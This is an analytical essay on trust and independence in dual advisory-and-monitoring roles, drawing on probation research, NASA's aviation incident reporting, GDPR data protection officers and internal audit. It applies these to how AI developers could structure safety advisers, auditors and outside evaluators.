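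Skeem, Eno Louden, Polaschek and Camp (2007) developed a questionnaire for helpers who also have power over the people they help, because existing questionnaires were about therapists, whose clients mostly come by choice and don't risk prison by coming. Someone on probation rates how often each of 30 statements about their officer is true, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The statements cover caring and fairness, trust, and toughness. One trust statement, which Skeem (2007) lists in *Probation, mental health, and mandated treatment*, is about feeling safe enough to talk frankly to the officer when something is wrong. Toughness means talking down to people and making unreasonable demands, so an officer can score low on it and still enforce every rule.

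The first sample was 90 people with mental disorders and their nine specialist officers. *Relationship influences for probationers with mental disorder* (Skeem, 2007) reports that better relationships predicted fewer violations and revocations over the following year. *The Parolee–Parole Officer Relationship as a Mediator of Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Blasko, Friedmann and colleagues, 2015) adds that Skeem's team checked the questionnaire on another 320 people, and that those who saw their officers as tougher had more violations. Officers whom people rated highly also confronted them less often in meetings, but the correlation was only −0.25, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

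Kennealy, Skeem, Manchak and Eno Louden (2012) then gave the questionnaire to 109 parolees from the general population of offenders. Parolees who rated their officers as more caring and fair were less likely to be rearrested by the end of the study. Trust and toughness also predicted arrests, but neither improved the prediction once the researchers accounted for caring and fairness. Skeem (2024) reports in *Firm, Fair & Caring Relationships = Foundation for Effective Probation Supervision* that the overall result held after they controlled for each person's personality and prior risk of reoffending.

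Skeem breaks fairness down into clarity, voice and respect. A fair officer explains the rules, listens when the person disagrees, and applies the rules calmly while giving reasons. Researchers on courts and policing call a similar idea *procedural justice*: people accept an authority's decisions more readily when the authority reaches them fairly. This would explain how trust can survive in a dual role, because someone who can predict how the officer will use their power, and expects to be heard first, has less to fear from an honest conversation. A participant in one of Skeem's focus groups said that when officers threaten people with jail instead, "they'll stop coming in because they're afraid."

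Both studies are correlational. People who would have stayed out of trouble anyway may get on better with their officers, and statistical controls account only for the differences researchers measured. The officer also decides which violations to report, so a friendly relationship could lead to fewer recorded violations without any change in behaviour. Kennealy and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because the police make most arrests. But neither study counted what people told their officers, so although they show that people can feel safe with someone who has power over them, they don't show that those people admitted anything.

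### Later studies of probation and parole

Blasko and colleagues found stronger evidence about cause in a randomised trial of 480 parolees who had drug problems. About half had the usual supervision. The others had 12 weekly sessions with a specially trained parole officer, and a treatment counsellor joined every second session so that all three could agree on what they expected of one another. After three months, this group gave their officers an average rating of 170 points, compared with 157 in the other group, and scored them higher on trust. The officers kept all their powers, so the trial is good evidence that someone in a dual role can earn trust by working differently.

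Whether the extra trust changed behaviour is much less clear. Over nine months, 33% of the parolees with the new sessions reported a violation other than drug use, compared with 37% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Violations per 100 days in the community differed far more, at 0.2 and 2.9 respectively, but that average probably depends heavily on a few people who spent little time out of custody. In both groups, each extra point on the trust scale went with roughly 6% lower odds of a violation. Again, trust may not be the cause, because parolees at high risk of reoffending tended to rate their officers lower.

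Other studies support this. Chamberlain's *Parolee–Parole Officer Rapport* found more reoffending among parolees who had a bad relationship with their officer. *The Impact of Procedural Justice on Non-Compliance During Community Supervision*, by Caudy, Alward and colleagues, followed 667 people and found an indirect link between fair treatment and better compliance. In *Beyond “pains” and “gains”*, a study of how probation affects health, 90% of participants agreed that their officer treated them fairly, and 75% agreed that they got support when they needed it.

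The most awkward result comes from Australia. For *Evaluation of the Practice Guide for Intervention (PGI)*, Chong, Cassidy and Howard (2024) asked officers in New South Wales, the people they supervised and observers to fill in a short version of Skeem's questionnaire. Among 489 people whose officers had rated the relationship, each extra point for trust on the seven-point scale was associated with 66% higher odds of a breach or revocation within a year, but not with new convictions. Chong and colleagues suggest that people in trusting relationships may have disclosed things that were then used against them.

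If they are right, trust had survived the dual role, but it harmed the people who trusted their officers. The finding may not hold up, because observers' ratings of trust predicted nothing, and Chong and colleagues didn't count disclosures either. But it is what one would expect if officers act on what they hear, and it means that a low violation rate is a poor test of candour, since a person who hides everything may have no recorded violations.

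The same study gives officers a reason to doubt their own impressions. For 116 sessions, both the officer and the supervised person rated the relationship, and their scores showed no significant correlation. Many scores were close to the maximum, which may partly explain this, and only 189 of the 1,130 people under supervision returned a rating. Still, an AI safety adviser who is sure that engineers would mention a problem should probably ask someone else to check whether they would.

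### Why the FAA gave pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

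In spring 1975 the FAA invited pilots, controllers and others to report such incidents. But the FAA could also fine pilots or suspend their licences, so they distrusted the offer, and the programme achieved little. By August the FAA had agreed to let NASA collect the reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current guidance, explains that this was meant to protect reporters' anonymity and so increase the flow of information. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, recalls that many pilots were sceptical early on.

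The FAA didn't test the two arrangements side by side, and some of the growth in reports may have come from publicity or from pilots getting used to the idea. But the FAA had good reason to want its own programme to succeed, so its decision to give up the reports is fairly convincing.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps NASA takes to remove identities from incident reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days. A strip at the top of the form gives the reporter's name and contact details, so an analyst can phone to ask what happened. NASA then sends the strip back as a receipt, keeps no copy, deletes other details that could identify anyone involved, and destroys the original report. The FAA says nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

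The FAA still learns about the hazard. NASA can't order repairs itself, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts, without names, to the FAA and others who can fix a confusing chart or a faulty beacon. In the worked disclosure example, this arrangement would lower the downside *C* of reporting without lowering the chance that the monitor hears of the problem. Apollo's attestation rule at OpenAI gives less protection to the person who spoke, since Apollo may have to take the remark to the company.

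### Immunity and its limits

Keeping names from the FAA doesn't stop it from learning of a violation in another way, and Air Facts Journal points out that it usually has other information about the incident. The FAA may then still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
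- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The promise of confidentiality also does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, without removing the names.

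The offer to waive penalties gives pilots the strongest reason to report what the FAA is likely to discover anyway. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller is watching can protect their licence by filing a report. A pilot who nearly makes a serious mistake that nobody else notices has no penalty to waive, so to file a report they have to care about warning others and trust NASA to keep their identity secret. Reports of these unnoticed near-mistakes are probably more valuable, since they may be the only way anyone learns of the danger.

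### What the number of reports can't show

The system has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The monthly average for 2025 was 11,000, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics.

These figures show that many people are willing to use the system, but they don't show how many incidents go unreported, because nobody knows how many occurred. Mechanics may send few reports because they make few mistakes, because there are fewer of them, or because they trust NASA less. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so pilots had fewer flights to report on. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* page warns. *Aviation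 Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation reference entry, advises caution about any statistic based only on how often a problem appears in the reports.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. When reports declined in a separate programme, the Air Charter Safety Foundation told AIN that flying might have become safer or that employees might have taken part less. It thought the second explanation could be more likely, because NASA was still receiving so many reports.

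One way to estimate the gap would be to compare crews' reports with the data that many airlines collect automatically from their aircraft. If the data showed 100 altitude errors and crews had reported 60 of them, the reporting rate for that kind of error would be 60%. The comparison would be of little use for mistakes that leave no trace in the data, such as a misunderstanding that a crew corrected in time.

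### An AI tester with a doubtful result

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer tests the biology filter on 200 long conversations, and it lets through six requests it should have blocked. On a second run it lets through none. The first test may have been flawed, or the filter may be unreliable. A safety adviser could help find out which, but the same adviser will judge in June whether the filter meets the company's policy. The researcher could tell the adviser about both runs or report only the second.

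The company could copy NASA's arrangement and have someone else collect doubtful results without names. This works for pilots because each is one of thousands. Testers on a small team would be easy to identify even without names, so the company may have to make the dual role more trustworthy.

Probation suggests that regular contact could help build trust. Parolees under ordinary supervision in Blasko and colleagues' trial had to see their officer between one and four times a month, which gave the officer many chances to show how they used their power. A pilot who distrusted the FAA in 1975, by contrast, could choose not to write to it. The tester, like the parolee, has to see the adviser regularly. But a tester can attend every meeting and still leave out the first run, much as some people on probation turn up and, in Skeem's description of low trust, disclose nothing of substance. An outside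 evaluator who stays for three weeks has less time to earn more trust than that.

The adviser should also tell the tester in March about the June verdict. The probation studies can't show how much this warning matters, because everyone in them already knew that their officer could report them. Pilots also knew about the FAA's power, and it discouraged them from reporting incidents. A warning alone will therefore not produce trust, and it may lead the tester to share less in March. Giving no warning is probably worse, because a tester who mentions the six failures to a helpful colleague and then reads about them in a launch report is likely to say less next time and to tell others why.

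Clear rules and fair treatment matter in both cases. A pilot can check the four conditions before filing, and a good probation officer explains what will happen and listens before acting. An AI developer could promise that nobody who reports a doubtful result within 10 days will suffer for an honest mistake. It could also promise that the adviser will repeat the test before drawing conclusions and that the tester can comment on the write-up. It could exclude deliberate falsification from this protection, as the FAA excludes deliberate violations.

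Such rules can cover how the company treats the tester, but they can't guarantee that the launch will go ahead, and colleagues may resent whoever delayed it. If Chong and colleagues' explanation is right, confiding in an officer can leave people worse off even when they trust that officer. Rules about acceptable AI risk also leave more to judgment than a rule about altitude, so the tester has to trust the adviser's judgment as well as the procedure. Even if the tester feels fairly treated, that doesn't show the board that the adviser's verdict is sound.

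The tester's choice will also depend on what the adviser could find out without being told. Probation officers have drug tests and police records, and the FAA has its own sources, so its waiver is worth something to pilots. If the developer's systems log every test, the tester reveals little by mentioning the first run and may get credit for it. If the only record is on the tester's laptop, a promise to waive penalties offers almost nothing. Logs probably won't be enough without such a promise, though, because the FAA could already learn of many violations in 1975 and pilots still didn't come forward.

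A complete log would also let the company calculate what share of doubtful test results its testers report, a figure that NASA lacks for aviation incidents. If the log showed 40 doubtful results in a quarter and testers had mentioned 30 of them, the share would be 75%. The company could then see whether the share fell after a tester's report delayed a launch.

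## Data protection officers: a law that puts both roles in one post

An AI developer that wanted one adviser to both help its testers and judge their work would have to write its own rules for the job. The European Union has put such rules into law for personal data. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires many organisations to appoint a *data protection officer*, who advises the organisation on handling people's data lawfully and monitors whether it does.

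Nearly all public bodies must have a data protection officer. So must companies whose main business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale, or handling large amounts of sensitive data such as health records. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor. More than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer by 2023, according to research cited in the European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024). The EDPB brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR.

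### The officer's tasks and protections

Article 39 of the GDPR requires the officer to "inform and advise" the organisation and its staff about their legal duties, and to monitor whether they comply with the law and the organisation's own policies. The officer must also cooperate with the regulator and act as its contact. Before an organisation uses data in a way that puts people's rights at high risk, it must carry out an *impact assessment*, a study of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The officer advises on this study if asked, and monitors how the organisation carries it out.

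Suppose a hospital wants to give patients' records to a company that predicts who will miss an appointment. The officer might advise the hospital to remove the names and require the company to delete the records after 30 days. The hospital's managers decide whether to take this advice, and the hospital answers to the regulator for the result. Some months later, the officer checks whether the company is deleting the records.

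Article 38 protects the officer's position:

- The organisation must involve the officer properly, and in good time, in everything that concerns personal data.
- It must give the officer the resources to do the job.
- It may not instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks.
- It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for carrying them out.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
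- The officer must keep the work confidential, as far as EU or national law requires.
- The officer may have other duties, but the organisation must make sure that they don't create a conflict of interests.

Most of these rules limit the employer's power over the officer. Confidentiality may also make staff more willing to talk to the officer. The rule on conflicts of interest limits officers from reviewing their own work, but how far depends on what counts as a conflict.

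### Advising without deciding

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC worked for a German company and chaired its works council, which represents the staff. In 2015 the company also made FC its data protection officer. It removed FC from that post in December 2017, at the request of the regional data protection regulator, and later argued that nobody could properly hold both positions. FC sued to keep the post.

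The CJEU held that an officer can't have other duties that would involve determining "the objectives and methods" of processing personal data, meaning why and how an organisation uses it, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. National courts must apply the test case by case, looking at how the organisation works and at its internal rules. The CJEU left it to the German courts to decide whether chairing the works council failed the test.

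The CJEU also considered a German law that lets a company remove its officer only for "just cause", even when the reason has nothing to do with the officer's work. The court accepted this extra protection, provided that it doesn't keep someone in the post who is no longer qualified or who has a conflict of interests. Job security is supposed to protect the officer's independence, which a conflict of interests undermines.

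The test allows one person to advise and monitor, but not to also decide. In the hospital, the officer may recommend deleting the records after 30 days and then check that it happens. A hospital director who had approved the project couldn't be the officer. The safety researcher who suggested a second biology filter in March would probably pass a similar test in June, as long as the engineers had been free to reject the idea. If the researcher had approved the filter's design, they would have a conflict of interest in giving the June verdict.

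The CJEU's test allows officers to judge work that they only recommended, which is self-review in the wider sense. There is a reasonable case for drawing the line at decisions. An adviser can admit a mistake more easily than someone who made the decision, is responsible for it and may have to defend it. Decisions are also easier for an outsider to identify, since they are usually signed. But the difference shrinks when managers always do what the officer recommends, because the officer has then in effect designed the system, even if somebody else signed for it.

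### The fines in Belgium and Berlin

The Belgian case began when a company invited customers to switch to electronic bills and sent some of the invitations and bills to the wrong email addresses. The regulator investigated and found that the company's data protection officer was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. The regulator left the company's name out of its *Décision quant au fond 18/2020 du 28 avril 2020* (2020), but Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020) identifies it as Proximus, Belgium's largest telecommunications operator.

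Proximus replied that these posts were purely advisory and that the officer made no decisions about processing data. The regulator accepted that the three departments might advise the rest of the company, but pointed out that the officer ran them. The head of a department decides why and how it uses personal data, so nobody independent could check how audit, risk or compliance handled data. These departments exist largely to check other people's work, so the ruling means that even two monitoring jobs can conflict if one of them includes running a department.

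The regulator also worried that staff might be less candid with a data protection officer who ran internal audits. An audit can turn up facts that lead to an employee's dismissal, and the regulator thought that evaluating staff conflicted with the officer's position of trust. Proximus said that its head of audit neither evaluated individual employees nor made decisions about them. The regulator still concluded that combining the posts might leave staff too little confidentiality. It based this on the possible effect of the arrangement and cited no employee who had kept quiet for this reason.

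The regulator cleared Proximus of another charge. Inspectors had complained that the company merely informed the officer of its final assessment of a data leak's risk. The regulator said that telling an officer about decisions only afterwards would make the role meaningless, but found it plausible that this officer had given advice before the decision. In that case, it said, managers were right to make the final decision without the officer, who should not share responsibility for it.

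The regulator fined Proximus €50,000 and gave it three months to fix the problem. For this kind of breach, the GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Proximus's turnover was about €3.9 billion in 2019, so the maximum would have been roughly €78 million. The regulator called the breach serious but found no sign that it was intentional.

Berlin's regulator, the BlnBDI, was harsher with a smaller business, in a case it describes in *Interessenkonflikt des betrieblichen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2022). The data protection officer of one company in an e-commerce group was also managing director of two others that handled its customer service and orders. The officer therefore had to monitor whether two companies under their own management obeyed the law.

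The BlnBDI warned the company in 2021. A year later the same person still held all three posts, and the regulator imposed a fine of €525,000, which was not yet final when it was announced. The BlnBDI held against the company its deliberate decision to keep the officer in place for almost a year after the warning, but reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and had ended the conflict during the proceedings. DataGuidance reports that this was the BlnBDI's largest fine of 2022, when its fines totalled €716,575. Norway's regulator later followed the CJEU's reasoning when it imposed a fine of 4 million kroner, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*.

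The Belgian and Berlin regulators both punished the arrangement itself, and neither pointed to a violation that the officer had overlooked or played down. The arrangement is easier to prove than bias, because a regulator can see it in an organisation chart but would struggle to show that an officer went easy on a particular department. The cases therefore show that the rule can be enforced, but not how much better officers monitor when companies obey it.

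### The protections in practice

In 2023, twenty-five European regulators investigated how organisations treat their data protection officers. Most used a common questionnaire, which produced 17,490 responses. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published the results in January 2024. Only 2,382 responses came from officers, and the rest came from organisations, which had a reason to describe their compliance generously. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are medians of the national results.

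Conflicting tasks were common. About 17% of respondents said their officer took part in decisions about processing personal data, which is close to what the CJEU's test forbids. About 33% said their officer drafted or carried out impact assessments. That is the organisation's job, and an officer who does it then has to evaluate their own work. Up to 15 of the regulators reported likely conflicts of interest or risks to officers' independence.

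Only 46% of officers worked full time in the post. In regulators' surveys of private companies, an average of 91% of respondents thought the officer had enough resources, compared with 66% in their surveys of public bodies. On average, 17% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to the highest level of management. The most common expectation was a report once or twice a year. About 14% said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 prohibits.

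Dismissals and penalties were rare, with no country above 4.4%. This may mean that the ban works, that employers don't admit to breaking it, or that officers avoid making criticisms that would get them into trouble.

Officers' own answers were less favourable than those of organisations.

| Average of national results | Answers from organisations | Answers from officers |
|---|---|---|
| Officer also has a management role | 8% | 19% |
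| Organisation always involves or consults the officer on data issues | 28% | 21% |
| Officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| Organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |

Most regulators surveyed only one of the two groups, so part of the gap may come from differences between countries. It would still be unwise to ask only an AI developer's managers whether its safety staff had the access they needed.

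The survey can't show whether staff confide in their officers, because it didn't question the staff. An officer without enough information may have colleagues who hide problems, or may not be invited to the right meetings. Proximus told the Belgian regulator that it relied on employees' loyalty and professionalism to report data leaks through an internal tool, but it gave no estimate of how many leaks went unreported.

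An employee who mentions a leak to the data protection officer also can't easily tell who else will hear about it. Under the GDPR, the officer has a duty of confidentiality, but also reports to top management and cooperates with a regulator that can fine the company. National law partly determines what the officer must keep secret, which adds to the uncertainty. An officer could make this clearer by explaining at the start of a conversation what they would have to pass on, as a good probation officer does.

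### A safety officer on the same model

An equivalent post at an AI developer would need most of what Article 38 provides. The officer would join projects early, when engineers can still change safeguards easily, and would report to the board. The CJEU's test would apply fairly directly. The officer could recommend and check safeguards, but could not decide what to train a model to do, which safeguards to use or whether to release the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would fail this test because he or she decides on releases together with the chief executive.

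The obvious drawback is that the AI developer's officer could not block a launch. A data protection officer can't stop a project either, but managers who overrule one know that a regulator that can fine them may ask why. For the AI post to have similar influence, a public authority would need the expertise to understand the officer's objections and the power to act on them. The developer should also have to record its reasons whenever it rejects the officer's advice. Only 35% of respondents to the EDPB's survey said that their organisation always did so, which suggests that developers would not do it consistently if it were voluntary.

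A ban on penalising the officer for doing the job would cover more than California's frontier AI law, which probably doesn't protect staff who report a danger only to an outside evaluator. Under a rule like Article 38, the question in Tomek Korbak's case would have been whether OpenAI dismissed him for carrying out his tasks, which he says included talking to METR. OpenAI could still have argued that he carried them out improperly. The CJEU allows employers to remove an officer who doesn't do the job as the law requires, so a court would have had to settle the same disputed facts.

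The employer would also still pay the officer. According to the CJEU, the GDPR protects officers against any decision that puts them at a disadvantage for doing their job. A pay cut the week after a critical report would be a clear example. It would be much harder to prove that a missed promotion or a slightly smaller bonus was a penalty for the officer's work. The EDPB suggests writing the conditions of the job into an engagement letter and letting officers collect evidence of interference. One national regulator warned that officers who don't control their own budget may hesitate to criticise, for fear of cuts. An outside officer with several clients depends less on each of them, but may have too little time for any of them.

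The GDPR also does not stop officers from reviewing the results of their own advice. If anything, the problem grows as an organisation behaves better, because the officer then inspects more of what they recommended. In the hospital example, the officer can check fairly objectively whether the company deletes the records after 30 days, but is badly placed to judge whether 30 days was the right limit. An AI safety officer could likewise check that the second biology filter is running for every user, including contractors, but someone who had not recommended the filter should judge whether it is good enough.

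## Internal audit, reporting lines and legal duties at AI developers

If a safety officer recommended the second biology filter, someone else has to judge whether it is good enough. At many large companies, that could be internal audit, which reports to the board rather than to management. AI developers seem to have been slow to set up such a unit for the risks of their models. Schuett (2024) found no sign that any leading developer had one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, still saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about how developers govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

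Anthropic may hire internal auditors because it is preparing to go public, and listed companies normally have them. But internal auditors have traditionally focused on finance, so a developer could have a well-staffed audit unit in which nobody looks at AI risk.

### The case for internal audit

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is. In Schuett's account, the head of internal audit then tells the board how far to trust that estimate. For example, the risk officer might report that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests, and the auditor might add that it was tested only in English.

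Auditors could also sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework. Schuett expects problems here because a developer can be required to pause if a safeguard is inadequate, and pausing costs so much that staff have a strong incentive to find the safeguard adequate. The people who develop a model also run many of its tests during training, and may unintentionally play down a worrying result.

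Schuett would also let employees bring concerns to the auditors. An engineer could tell them about a secret project without leaking anything, and the auditors wouldn't answer to the manager the engineer was worried about.

Schuett reviews studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. The link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The studies are also weak evidence about audits of AI risk, because they mostly concern money, where auditors can usually tell what a correct record looks like.

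Schuett concedes that auditors would slow releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. Managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who formally answer only to the board. Few people understand both auditing and AI, so developers would have to train auditors in AI or safety specialists in auditing. Schuett treats these problems as reasons to design the unit carefully and to have outside reviewers too. Brundage and colleagues are stricter, and consider internal audit on its own too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance.

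To limit self-review, the IIA's professional standards presume that auditors are not objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The rule is looser for advice. If an internal audit unit has advised on something it will now audit, its head must confirm that the advice doesn't compromise the audit and must choose the staff accordingly. An engineer who built the biology filter and joined internal audit in April could not audit it in June. If an auditor had only advised on the filter, a colleague in the same unit could probably audit it.

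Gomez and colleagues see the same problem when a developer recruits auditors from its own safety teams. They suggest a cooling-off period, which banking supervisors also recommend. Such a period is awkward for a new audit unit, because most people with the right skills will have spent the past year building what it needs to audit.

### Who does the audits and what they can see

A developer can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can read secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging its own work. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the developer must share secrets with the firm, which may also hope to sell it consulting.

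Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The head could let only employees see the most sensitive material and have the specialists work from the employees' answers. That protects secrets, but the specialists have to trust the employees, much as readers of METR's November report had to trust METR. A developer can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

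What auditors can conclude depends on what they see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, which would tell auditors different things about the biology filter:

| Information | Examples | What it could reveal about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is responsible for it |
| Procedural | System documents, test methods | How it should work |
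| Operational | Interviews, incident records | That engineers have doubts about long conversations |
| Technical | Logs, code, test results | That it is off for some users |

With only the first two kinds, auditors can judge whether a safeguard is well designed but not whether it works. Equifax, an American credit agency, had written procedures for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach but had failed to patch a known weakness. If a developer refuses to share technical information, Gomez and colleagues think auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

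Checking whether a filter is on takes less specialised knowledge than judging how dangerous a model is. Auditors of ordinary computer systems already check access controls and logs, and Gomez and colleagues expect much of the auditors' method to carry over to AI. An auditor with access to the logs but no background in AI might therefore have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

Timing is harder because companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so an auditor who first heard about the biology filter two weeks before launch could not finish in time. Automated checks could confirm every day that the filter was running, leaving auditors free to examine questions that need judgment.

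### The EU's code of practice

European law gives developers a reason to create posts like these. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission says these companies can rely on the safety chapter of its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta had declined to sign when ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) came out.

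Under Commitment 8 of the code, signatories divide responsibility for *systemic risk*, roughly large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, lists four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run research and product development |
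| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board or another independent body |

A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to meet the measure, though it can choose another. The code puts support and monitoring under one heading, so the same executive helps the teams and checks on them. It allows a dual role at this level, as the Three Lines Model does, but makes the executive less dependent on the teams by keeping the post separate from research and products, and gives the final check to somebody else. In 2024, Jared Kaplan was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a combination that would have been hard to fit into this scheme.

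The wording on assurance requires companies to have an internal audit function "or equivalent", and external assurance only "as appropriate". A developer could probably comply by assigning assurance to a subcommittee with a few staff.

The auditors would also be applying the company's own standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must set the limit in advance so that they can't easily relax it just before a launch. An auditor could confirm that a filter met the company's limit, but the board would need somebody else to assess whether the limit was sensible.

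METR (2025) has published a free template for a safety framework under the code that includes a section on who is responsible for risk. If a developer adopted the template and later asked METR whether it had assigned those responsibilities well, METR would partly be assessing its own work. Publishing the template reduces this problem because anyone can compare it with METR's assessment.

The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. As with California's law, this protection does not seem to cover someone who tells only an embedded evaluator.

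Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, seek access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and asked for the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A unit of that size could read a developer's organisation chart and also interview its auditors to find out whether they feel free to disagree with management.

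### Audits under American state law

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits starting in 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer but names no authority to decide who qualifies.

The developer still chooses and presumably pays the auditor. An auditor checking compliance can also find that a developer kept its promises without judging whether they were good enough. Anthropic's policy already provides for a similar yearly check on its procedures. The Illinois duty is firmer because Anthropic can't remove it by revising the policy, which is how it removed the word "separate" from its rule on internal reviewers.

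Other legislators are focusing on who may act as an evaluator. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status by showing their expertise, independence and methods, but developers don't have to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing could make auditors more honest if they risked losing the licence for a careless report, because losing a client would no longer be their only worry.

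### Rules for outside monitors

Laws like these don't specify how evaluators and developers should deal with each other day to day. Brundage and colleagues focus on money and careers. They want audit firms to keep assurance strictly separate from consulting. They also want people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, to wait before working on their former employer or client. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Because experts are scarce, a recent employee of a developer could still contribute to an audit as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task.

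Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15%. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fee would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or having auditors also take clients from outside frontier AI.

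Charnock and colleagues focus on access, and think embedded evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should agree or give a specific reason for refusing. Under their proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrow categories of sensitive information, and would publish its own plan for responding to the evaluators' recommendations.

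Under Charnock and colleagues' plan, serious problems go to a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, before they reach the board or a government. That order is sensible for a bug that needs fixing quickly, but not for a complaint that the officer approved an inadequate safeguard. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the employee may have reasons to play down a finding. An evaluator could avoid the problem by sending every serious finding to the board on the same day it goes to the officer.

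Kalkar and colleagues distrust the embedded model and see early signs of capture in the growing tendency to treat independent evaluators as "embedded" assessors who work on a developer's terms. Evaluators and developers' staff often know one another socially and share views about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things. Charnock and colleagues accept that long proximity threatens independence, and suggest having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. This would help counter personal loyalty to the developer's staff but would do less about shared views, because the reviewers probably hold them too.

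Kalkar and colleagues want a public or standalone body to decide who may evaluate, and an impartial authority to settle disputes about access. A fund would pay the evaluators, so the company under review would not pay them directly. If a developer withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it could not reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. That is fair if the company is hiding logs that would show whether a filter was running, but less fair if the withheld evidence would also help somebody break the filter, so the dispute needs an impartial judge.

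Each group has its own interests. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, runs an evaluation group that might gain from the wider market they recommend, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that already assess frontier developers. The two concerns are still compatible, because an evaluator can work in Anthropic's offices while someone other than Anthropic decides how long it stays and who pays for it.

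### The cost of keeping monitors apart

Moving monitors outside the company would create other problems. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, David Woods, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, argued that a safety organisation should be independent enough to challenge what senior managers assume. But he said it should also be involved in some everyday decisions, informed about how people really do the work, and informative, so that managers learn something they can act on.

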